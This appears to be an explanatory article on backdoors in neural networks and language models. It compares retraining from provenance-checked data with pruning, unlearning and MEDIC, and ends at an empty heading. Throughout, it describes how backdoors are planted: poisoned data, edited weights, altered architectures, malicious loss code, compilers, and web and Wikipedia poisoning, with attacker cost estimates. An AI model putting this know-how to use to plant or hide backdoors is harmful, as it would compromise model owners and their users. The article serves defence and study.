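# Removing a Backdoor from a Neural Network: Retraining from Verified Data Compared with Pruning and Unlearning

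## What a backdoor is and what it means to remove one

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An owner who suspects one can either train a new network on data of verified origin or try to repair the existing network. How well either approach works depends on how the backdoor got in and how strictly the owner defines "removed".

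The classic case is the road-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an image network trained to tell US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. The researchers copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign in each copy, and changed the copy's label to "speed limit". Each copy is a poisoned example, meaning one that an attacker plants or alters to teach the network a backdoor, and the yellow square is the trigger. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Its clean accuracy, the average share of ordinary photographs it classified correctly, was 89.3%. A network trained without the poisoned examples scored 90.0%, and a buyer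 would be unlikely to reject the backdoored network over a difference of 0.7 points. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A sticker also lowers the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, though far less. In a second attack, Gu and colleagues tried to cause any wrong label rather than a particular one. The yellow square cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%, and the clean network's from 90.0% to 82.0%. For attacks of this kind, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it, which gives 98.5% for the backdoored network and 8.9% for the clean one. A repaired network should therefore be compared with a clean reference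 model, one trained in the same way but never poisoned, rather than expected to reach an ASR of zero.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each combine the numbers from the previous layer into one output number, the activation. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each input counts. In image networks, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that starts from the existing weights.

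Poisoned examples count towards the loss like any others, so training favours weights that give correct labels on ordinary signs and the attacker's label on signs with the sticker. In the road-sign network backdoored to give any wrong label, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the image contained the trigger.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that performs a main task on inputs without a certain feature and the attacker's task on inputs with it. This feature, the trigger, can be something added to the input, such as a sticker, or something already there, such as a person's name in a film review. In language models, the attacker's task can be an action as well as a wrong label. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)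 describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to carry out a malicious activity when given a certain phrase.

### How a backdoor gets in

In the road-sign case, the attacker poisoned the training data. Poisoning does not always require control of the labels. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker can alter examples but somebody else labels them. These usually need more poisoned examples than attacks in which the attacker controls the labels.

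Language models are vulnerable to backdoors because their developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. On 92.7% of triggered prompts, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is lenient, but fair for an agent that meets the same trigger many times. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Models trained without the poison never produced the command.

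An attacker with access to the finished model can insert a backdoor by changing the weights directly, without poisoning the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this by hand in image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96% and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points or less.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) showed how small such an edit can be in a language model. The researchers searched the last feed-forward block of several agent models for dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They rewrote the weights of a few of these neurons so that each pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command when the trigger is present. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on the length of the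 command, and a short command is enough to download and run a longer program. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they edited seven of the block's more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the new weights. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The attack was less successful on a 27-billion-parameter model, with an attack success rate of 51% using 23 sessions and 83.7% using about 2,400. These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the edited 27-billion-parameter model solved 37 and the original solved 41, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

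The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so models built in-house are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique. A detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of untouched ones, but all the edited models in that test were made with this one method. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the original ones, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

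The remaining way to plant a backdoor is through the software around the weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the part of the training code that computes the loss. Their code creates poisoned examples in memory during training, so inspecting the stored dataset would reveal nothing wrong. An attacker can also build the trigger detector into the network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, as Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues did in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). Even the compiler, the program that translates a finished model for a particular chip, can be used to activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave like clean ones until compilation, after which the trigger works every time.

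A remedy can work only if it targets the part of the system that contains the backdoor. Retraining from scratch discards all the weights, including any changes caused by poisoned examples or made by an intruder. But if the poisoned data is used again, the new network will relearn the backdoor, and compromised loss code will reintroduce it even when the data is clean. A backdoor built into the architecture does not depend on particular weights, so it can survive retraining. If an intruder edited the weights directly, the data may be clean, and filtering it would then be unnecessary. An owner who kept an untouched copy of the model can restore it without any training.

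Pruning and unlearning change only the weights, so they may work against poisoned data and edited weights, but they leave a malicious compiler or layer in place. Hong and colleagues stress that an attacker who edits the weights directly and knows which defence to expect can choose weights that withstand it. They conclude that no complete defence against such edits is possible in general. An owner often has to choose a remedy without knowing which route the attacker took.

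### The remedies and what each one requires

Retraining from scratch means training again from new, randomly initialised weights. It requires the full training data, enough computing power for a complete run, and code and an architecture that the owner trusts. For a road-sign classifier, the data may be a few thousand photographs. For a language model, it is a much larger corpus, such as the 100 billion tokens Hu and colleagues used for small models. The data must also be better than the original training data. In a provenance-checked dataset, somebody has recorded and verified the data's source and history, which guards against later tampering and unknown suppliers. Provenance checks do not show that the content is harmless, since a fully documented web page may have contained poison when it was first published. NIST therefore describes them as protection for a dataset that somebody has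 already filtered.

Pruning sets selected neurons, channels or weights to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Liu and colleagues observed that a backdoor tends to use spare neurons, which stay dormant on clean inputs, and based their version of pruning on this. The defender runs clean examples through the network, ranks the neurons by average activation and removes them one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. This requires a small set of clean examples and little computing power. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but without it cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) and must rely on clean accuracy alone to decide when to stop.

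Backdoor unlearning trains the model to stop associating the trigger with the attacker's output. The defender adds the trigger to clean inputs, gives them their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, so that producing the attacker's output raises the loss. This again requires only a modest amount of clean data, but it also requires a trigger. A defender who does not have the real one can try trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that acts as a trigger, and train against whatever it finds. According to NIST, methods of this kind generally assume a fixed pattern and have more difficulty with triggers that depend on meaning or change with the input. Zeng and colleagues point out that agents are also difficult because trigger inversion was designed for classifiers, where the attacker's goal is one of a short list of classes, while an agent's backdoor produces a command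 that the model generates token by token.

### Four meanings of "removed"

Researchers who report that they have removed a backdoor may mean any of four things, each more demanding than the one before.

1. The known trigger no longer fires.
2. Variants of the trigger do not fire either.
3. The model cannot relearn the backdoor faster than a clean reference model could learn it.
4. The model has the same statistical distribution as one trained as if the poison had never existed.

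The first is the easiest to measure. The tester applies the original trigger to a set of inputs and compares the ASR with that of a clean reference model. Benchmarks typically report the reduction in ASR, among other figures, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025). But the test covers only one pattern, and the network may have learned something broader. For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues trained responded to file paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned training examples.

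Testers can partly address this problem by trying variants of the trigger, such as a sticker of another colour, size or position, or a reworded phrase, but no list of variants is complete. "Does not fire" also cannot mean that no pattern fools the network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different inputs, work against models nobody has tampered with. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* similarly reports natural triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models. The requirement should be that variants of the attacker's trigger succeed no more often than they do on a clean reference model.

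A network can pass both tests and still contain most of the backdoor's mechanism. This is called a residual backdoor, and an attacker may be able to reactivate it. Testers can check for one by fine-tuning the repaired model and a clean reference model on the same few poisoned examples and comparing how quickly the ASR rises in each. A faster rise in the repaired model suggests a residual backdoor. A model that still responds to some variant of the trigger will also fail this test, because it has a head start. An owner who could train a clean reference model could use it to replace the damaged network, so the test is mostly for researchers, who plant their own backdoors and have the resources to train both models.

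The fourth meaning comes from machine unlearning, a field that mostly deals with removing the influence of particular training examples, whether or not they are malicious. Let D be the training data, S the poisoned examples in it, and A the training procedure. Training involves chance, in the starting weights among other things, so A(D) is a spread of possible models and not a single one. A repair procedure U counts as exact unlearning, in the definition that *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) uses, if the models it produces have the same distribution as A(D∖S), the models that training without S would give. A looser version allows a small error. For every set B of possible models it requires

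P[U's output is in B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖S) is in B] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that "untraining" would be a better name for this, because the aim is to match a retrained model, and a retrained model may still handle the deleted examples correctly. An untrained model should also match a retrained model's error rate, so an untrained road-sign classifier should misclassify signs with a yellow sticker about as often as a classifier that never had the backdoor.

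Retraining on D∖S meets this definition automatically, provided that S contains all the poison and that the code and architecture are sound. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) states that for non-convex models, which include deep networks, the only known approach to exact unlearning is to retrain all or parts of the model from scratch. Proofs for the looser version exist, but only for simpler models, altered training procedures or special conditions, and most work on deep networks tests for it by experiment. The definition also assumes that there is a set S to delete. If an attacker planted the backdoor by editing the weights directly, there is no such set, and the natural equivalent of the retrained model is the model before the edit.

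## Retraining from scratch: which backdoors disappeared and which survived

Discarding the weights removes a backdoor only if it was in the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this on VGG-11, a standard image network. They planted one backdoor by poisoning the training data, as Gu and colleagues had done, one by editing the finished weights with the method of Hong and colleagues, and one by changing the architecture. All three backdoors used a 3×3-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image as the trigger and were meant to make the network give any wrong label.

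The researchers first tested the backdoored network as the owner would receive it, with no changes. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. They trained 50 networks for each attack. Among those with a clean accuracy of at least 75%, they kept the one that the trigger damaged most, since a real attacker could do the same. The accuracies in the table are therefore the attacker's best results. The last two columns come from separate tests in which the owner fine-tuned or retrained the network on other images.

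| Where the backdoor was | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded slowly | Gone |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

The attack success rates (ASRs) in direct use were 87.6% for poisoned data, 74.5% for edited weights and 87.5% for the architecture. The network without a backdoor scored 4.4%. These rates use Liu and colleagues' formula for attacks of this kind. With ten classes, the rate can hardly go above 88%, because a network that always gives the same answer is right one time in ten.

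For the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied a classifier of German traffic signs, and the owner adapted it to Belgian signs using about 3,200 images. For the retraining test, the owner kept only the architecture, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network to recognise twelve celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each attack. When the original backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights, the retrained network reacted to the checkerboard trigger no more than a network that never had a backdoor. The backdoor in the altered architecture survived retraining. Accuracy on faces with the checkerboard fell to the level of guessing, and in the published examples the network labelled every such face as Will Smith. Accuracy on ordinary faces was also somewhat lower. Retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German signs gave the same pattern.

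The celebrity test was an easy test of retraining because the new network shared no weights or data with the old one. An owner who wants to rebuild the same classifier needs clean data for the same task, which may be much harder to get.

### Why the architectural backdoor survived

The altered architecture contains an extra connection that carries the original image past the trained layers to a later point in the network. Fixed arithmetic along this path produces a number close to zero for ordinary images and a very large one when the checkerboard is present. The network adds this number to its internal values, and a very large number outweighs them. The path has no trained weights, so retraining does not change it.

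The trained layers can still learn to cancel out such a path if it activates by accident on ordinary images, because the resulting errors raise the loss. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs. They also searched automatically for backdoored architectures, but fine-tuning disabled nearly all the backdoors they found this way within a few passes through the data. An architectural backdoor therefore survives reliably only if it stays inactive during training.

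Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, showed that an attacker can ensure a backdoor survives retraining by building it into the architecture. Their detectors use fixed logic to recognise a pattern the attacker chooses, and some of their designs override the network's output whenever the pattern appears. Training cannot correct the overridden output because it does not depend on the weights. The researchers built twelve types of architectural backdoor, and on CIFAR-10 all twelve had an ASR of 100% and did not reduce clean accuracy. When they trained the altered and original architectures from the same random seed, the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical, so comparing the weights with those of a trusted model would not reveal the backdoor.

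The direct remedy is to retrain with an architecture from a trusted source. Langford and colleagues also tried adding trainable layers before the input and after the output to distort the trigger before it reaches the fixed path. This disrupted their backdoors with a minor loss of performance, but they describe the protection as partial.

### Finding a hidden path before retraining

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey from the Alan Turing Institute, compares ways to detect such a path. The method that needs the fewest resources is to compare the model's exported plan of operations with a trusted copy of the intended architecture, looking for extra branches, direct links from input to output and unfamiliar operations. This can miss a path whose logic the attacker has spread over many layers, or one that a compiler adds later.

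Other methods, such as trigger inversion, search for inputs that activate the path. Trigger inversion is difficult when several conditions must hold at once. Looking for unusual activations on clean data does not help, since the path is inactive there. Formal verification can prove that no input within a small distance of a given example activates the path, but for networks with more than about ten million parameters, the proof programs run out of time or their estimates become too coarse to be useful. The survey recommends combining several methods.

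Nobody knows how common architectural backdoors are in practice. According to the survey, Protect AI's security scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million versions of public models and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds. Some warnings concerned structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

Reading the code is not reliable either. Langford and colleagues gave eleven people two minutes to inspect each of several model definitions and warned them that some might contain backdoors. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 inspections (37%) of backdoored definitions, and they suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 inspections of clean ones. The survey calls the participants professional reviewers, but five were undergraduates and five were PhD candidates. With so few people and so little time, the result is weak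 evidence about what a careful audit would find, and the researchers call it anecdotal. Six of the twelve backdoor types required nine lines of code or fewer, which leaves an auditor little to notice.

### What retraining guarantees, and on what conditions

If the owner discards the old weights, the new weights depend on the data, the architecture, the training code, the order of the examples and the random starting values. If the attacker influenced none of these, the new network is a clean reference model by definition. This holds for every possible trigger, and the owner does not need to know the trigger or even whether there was a backdoor. The owner also has to trust the compiler, which processes the network after training.

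Researchers have shown for each of these conditions what can happen when it fails. For the architecture, it is the experiment above.

Retraining from scratch can fail to remove a backdoor if the training data is still poisoned. The language models that Hu and colleagues poisoned started from random weights and still learned the backdoor.

Retraining from scratch on clean data can still produce a backdoored network if the training code has been altered. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image network from scratch on clean photographs from ImageNet (1.28 million images in 1,000 classes), using altered loss code. The network's accuracy on clean images was 65.3%, the same as without the attack, but it labelled 99% of images with a certain nine-pixel pattern as "hen". The attacker never saw the data or the finished network. The code did nothing until the network was almost trained, which limited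 the extra computing time that might have revealed it. A careful reader could find code like this, but automated tests were less likely to, because the tests in the popular code libraries that the researchers examined checked the format of the loss and not its value.

**A trusted order of examples.** Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, planted a backdoor using only clean images with correct labels. Training processes examples in small batches. For each batch it computes a gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would reduce the loss on that batch. Two quite different batches can have nearly the same gradient. The attacker therefore works out the gradient of a poisoned batch and looks for clean images X such that

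∇L(X) ≈ ∇L(poisoned batch),

where L is the loss. From these clean images the network learns roughly what the poisoned ones would have taught it.

On CIFAR-10, with a trigger that covered the whole image, an attacker who could compute gradients on the network itself got 91% of triggered images classified under the chosen label (standard deviation 13 points). An attacker who had to rely on a substitute network reached 68% (standard deviation 19 points). Ordinary poisoning reached over 99%, and the rate without any attack was about 10%. The method's success depends heavily on the trigger, and the best average with a pattern of nine white lines was 34%. Besides reordering the examples, the attacker chooses which ones to use and may repeat some, so checking a record of every batch against a random seed fixed in advance should expose the attack. Shumailov and colleagues similarly conclude that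 developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from.

Training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor if it starts from the old weights. Xu, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored image networks on small sets of clean images in *MEDIC* (CVPR 2023), and in the worst case the attack success rate fell only from 98.5% to 94.9%. New weights must also be random, because an attacker who can choose the starting values can influence the result. Shumailov and colleagues list choosing these values among the known attacks on training.

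*ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor while translating a finished network. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs. Retraining offers no protection because it happens before compilation, so the owner would have to find the backdoor in the compiled machine code. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* describes an attack that works with official, unmodified compilers. The attacker prepares a model in which the compiler's tiny numerical deviations are enough to change the answer. Retraining under clean conditions replaces the prepared weights, so it should remove this backdoor.

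An owner who controls the whole process can, in principle, check these conditions directly. An owner who pays a contractor to retrain the network also needs evidence that the contractor ran the training as agreed.

### What a retraining run costs

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the weights. For each parameter and each token, computing the model's output takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to change the weights takes about four more. A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text therefore needs

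6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes about 14,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on 256 chips. Fine-tuning the same model on a thousandth of the text would take a thousandth of the computation. Fully retraining a model ten times as large on ten times as much text would take a hundred times as much computation as fully retraining this one. The formula does not include checking the data, failed runs or the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

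Small image networks take far less computing to retrain. Bober-Irizar and colleagues completed all their experiments, with 50 training runs for each attack, in less than seven days on a single graphics card. Computing time is therefore hardly a reason for the owner of a road-sign classifier to avoid retraining, though a shortage of trustworthy images may be.

### MEDIC: new weights guided by the old network

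Xu and colleagues designed MEDIC for an owner who has only a little clean data. It trains a new network of the same structure from random weights and uses the suspect network as a guide. For CIFAR-10 the researchers used 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set. The new network learns the correct labels and also learns to reproduce the old network's internal activations on these images. For an image x, the loss for this copying is

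Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ((aᵢ(x) − bᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²,

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i in the old network, bᵢ(x) is the activation of the same neuron in the new one, and σᵢ is the usual spread of that neuron's activations. The weight wᵢ(x) measures the neuron's importance for this image. It is high if the neuron is unusually active and also strongly affects the classification. Neurons that serve mainly the backdoor should matter little on clean images, so the new network has little reason to copy them. A neuron with both functions can be important for some images, and then the new network copies only what it does on those.

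The researchers tested nine backdoors. The table gives the ASR for five of them.

| Backdoor | Before repair | After fine-tuning | After MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, as in BadNets | 100.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wave pattern over the image | 94.5% | 68.3% | 1.5% |
| Patch with correctly labelled poison | 100.0% | 89.2% | 16.8% |
| Photo filter | 100.0% | 62.0% | 17.8% |
| Trigger optimised to survive copying | 98.5% | 94.9% | 4.3% |

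Across all nine, MEDIC reduced the ASR to an average of 8.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. Its advantage over fine-tuning is in the difficult cases, since fine-tuning alone was enough to remove the fixed patch. The attacker's training method also affects how hard a backdoor is to remove. The backdoor with correctly labelled poison was hard to remove because the attacker had randomly cropped and resized the images during training. Without that step, fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 11.6%.

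The argument that copying can succeed where fine-tuning fails is based on a small mathematical example. A classifier computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ from two features of the input and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On clean inputs both features point to the right answer, but z₁ is a strong signal, between 0.1 and 1 in size, and z₂ is a weak one, at most 0.1. The trigger sets z₂ to a large positive value, and the attacker wants the answer "no", so w₂ must be negative. Take w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.9. Every clean input still gets the right answer, because the weak feature cannot outweigh the strong one. But if the trigger sets z₂ to 2, the sum is at most 1 − 1.8, and every "yes" becomes a "no".

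Fine-tuning starts from this negative w₂. Clean data pushes it up only slowly because z₂ is so small on clean inputs, so training may end before w₂ is high enough to disable the trigger. A new classifier starts with both weights at zero, and clean data pushes both up, so w₂ never becomes negative and the backdoor cannot form. Xu and colleagues prove this provided that the copying loss, which pulls w₂ towards its old value, makes up a small enough share of the total loss. The proof covers this two-feature classifier but not the networks they tested.

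They also estimate that MEDIC can be ten times faster than training from scratch. They infer this from the amount of data, not from measured running times. On CIFAR-10, copying needed at most a tenth as many examples to reach a similar accuracy. But each example takes more computation because the old network has to process it too. Computing the old network's activations and their effect on the result adds roughly four operations per parameter to the usual six. Unless the owner stores and reuses these results, the speedup would be closer to sixfold. The experiments involved only image classifiers, so they do not show that a language model's 2 × 10²² operations would shrink by a similar factor.

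MEDIC's guarantee is weaker than that of full retraining because the suspect network still influences the new one. Giving the copying loss more weight raised both clean accuracy and the ASR, and without the trigger, an owner cannot tell whether the weight is right. Copying all neurons equally left an average ASR of 36%. Using 5,000 clean images instead of 2,500 reduced the ASR for the backdoor with correctly labelled poison from 16.8% to 6.9%. The comparison has no clean reference model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 8.5% is ordinary error. MEDIC also keeps the old architecture, along with any backdoor built into it, because it matches the two networks neuron by neuron.

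## Choosing the data to retrain on: the 250-document poisoning experiments

Retraining on poisoned data brings the backdoor back, so an owner needs to know how little poisoned data is enough to do this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

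The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

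Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a fixed string) and then several hundred random tokens. The model learns from these documents to produce gibberish after the trigger. This backdoor is crude, but researchers can measure it in a pretrained language model without training it further.

They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens t₁ … tₙ it is

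exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then noticeably degraded. The measure differs from an attack success rate (ASR), since it gives the average damage to the text and not the share of prompts on which the trigger worked.

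With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

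Souly and colleagues found nearly the same result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. According to a curve they fitted to the results, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% when the dataset has 1,000 examples, and about 20 when it has 100,000. They warn that the exact form of such curves is sensitive to the data and the fitting method.

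### Why more clean data is not enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean text would remove a backdoor from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They planted it using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, each of which brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, and then trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly, and at a different pace for each mixture. For one mixture, it fell faster than for another at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

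In a related run, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped these reactions, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. A tester who tried approximate triggers would therefore have been less likely to notice the backdoor after clean training than before it.

These experiments do not show that a backdoor from pretraining would reach the users of a finished assistant. When the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which opposes the backdoor, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But an owner who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot count on later training to oppose it. Retraining on the old corpus with more clean text added would probably plant the backdoor again, so the owner has to remove the poisoned documents.

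If the owner knows the trigger and it is a fixed phrase, a text search will find the documents that contain it. Poison that nobody has identified is harder. Suppose a filter removes a share r of all poisoned documents. An attacker who plants M of them is left with M(1 − r), so to be left with 250 the attacker must plant

M = 250 / (1 − r).

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter would have to plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. At the same average length, 25,000 documents would still make up only 0.016% of the largest model's training text.

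The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document and that the survivors are as effective as the 250 in the experiment. It also assumes that the attacker can publish that many documents without attracting attention. The threshold in these experiments lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether it holds for more complex behaviour, such as an agent's harmful commands. If an attacker planted exactly 250 documents without expecting a filter, catching 60% of them would leave only 100, which was too few in the experiments.

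Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much an attacker would lose in practice by posting poison as comments on other people's web pages. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text for many language models, and simulated the attack on stored copies. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. The software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for form, language and quality. The chance that an attempt ends up in the training set is the product:

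0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At this rate, getting 250 documents to survive would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, far fewer than the poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough.

The filters in this test discarded nearly 95% of the poisoned pages, but mostly not because of the poison, since they also discarded 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Filters like these force an attacker to poison more pages, but they don't make the remaining data much cleaner. Rewriting the documents with another language model was more selective. It removed the signal from poison that produces gibberish, like that of Souly and colleagues, but about two thirds of the poison that made false or slanted claims kept its meaning.

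Filters have the most trouble catching text that imitates good data. Some opponents of AI run a service called Poison Fountain, which feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of its code and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the files. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages, and a small change in punctuation raised the share of its output that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. As far as the study shows, none of this material contains a backdoor, but the results demonstrate that the pipelines filter for form and not correctness. An attacker can also run the published filters before posting anything, and then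 the assumption that every document has an equal chance of being selected fails.

### What a provenance check does

Provenance checks look at an item's history instead of its content, and a thorough one has five parts.

1. The collector records the source of every item, such as a web address, a supplier or a named contributor.
2. At the moment of collection, the collector computes a cryptographic hash of the item. This is a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same code.
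3. The collector puts all items and hashes into a list, called a manifest, and signs it digitally. The signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since.
4. The collector records the date of each snapshot, which settles which version of a changing source the dataset contains.
5. A reviewer examines who could write to the source, and which contributions its moderators later removed.

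Before training, the owner computes the hash of every item again and discards those that do not match.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could replace images in a dataset when there are no hashes to check them against. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to put new images at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They searched for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

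Checking hashes stops this attack completely, and six of the datasets now publish them after a warning from Carlini and colleagues. Checking them also discards good data, because even a harmless change to a file changes its hash. In a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other online images had changed in some way, for example because a website had resized them.

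Snapshot dates matter for sources that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but model developers use periodic copies of the site, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. If an attacker edits the article just before then, the malicious text stays in the copy even if a volunteer deletes it from the live site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, leaving aside limits on editing and blocked accounts. The remedy is to wait before releasing the copy and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

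A poisoned article in an official copy has integrity, because the file has not changed since the collector recorded it, but its content is still harmful. Its source, date, hash and signature are all correct, so only the reviewer in the fifth step might notice the problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could make changes that look valid to a human reader and affect only the model, so the reviewer may miss it too.

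The web as a whole has no trusted version to compare with. Common Crawl has no moderators, and a web page can legitimately change completely between two visits. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting content only if it appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them, but they leave the details to future work.

After somebody finds a poisoned document, the owner can still use provenance records to find and remove everything else from the same source or contributor. This may remove poisoned documents that no filter would detect.

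### Clean-looking data from another model

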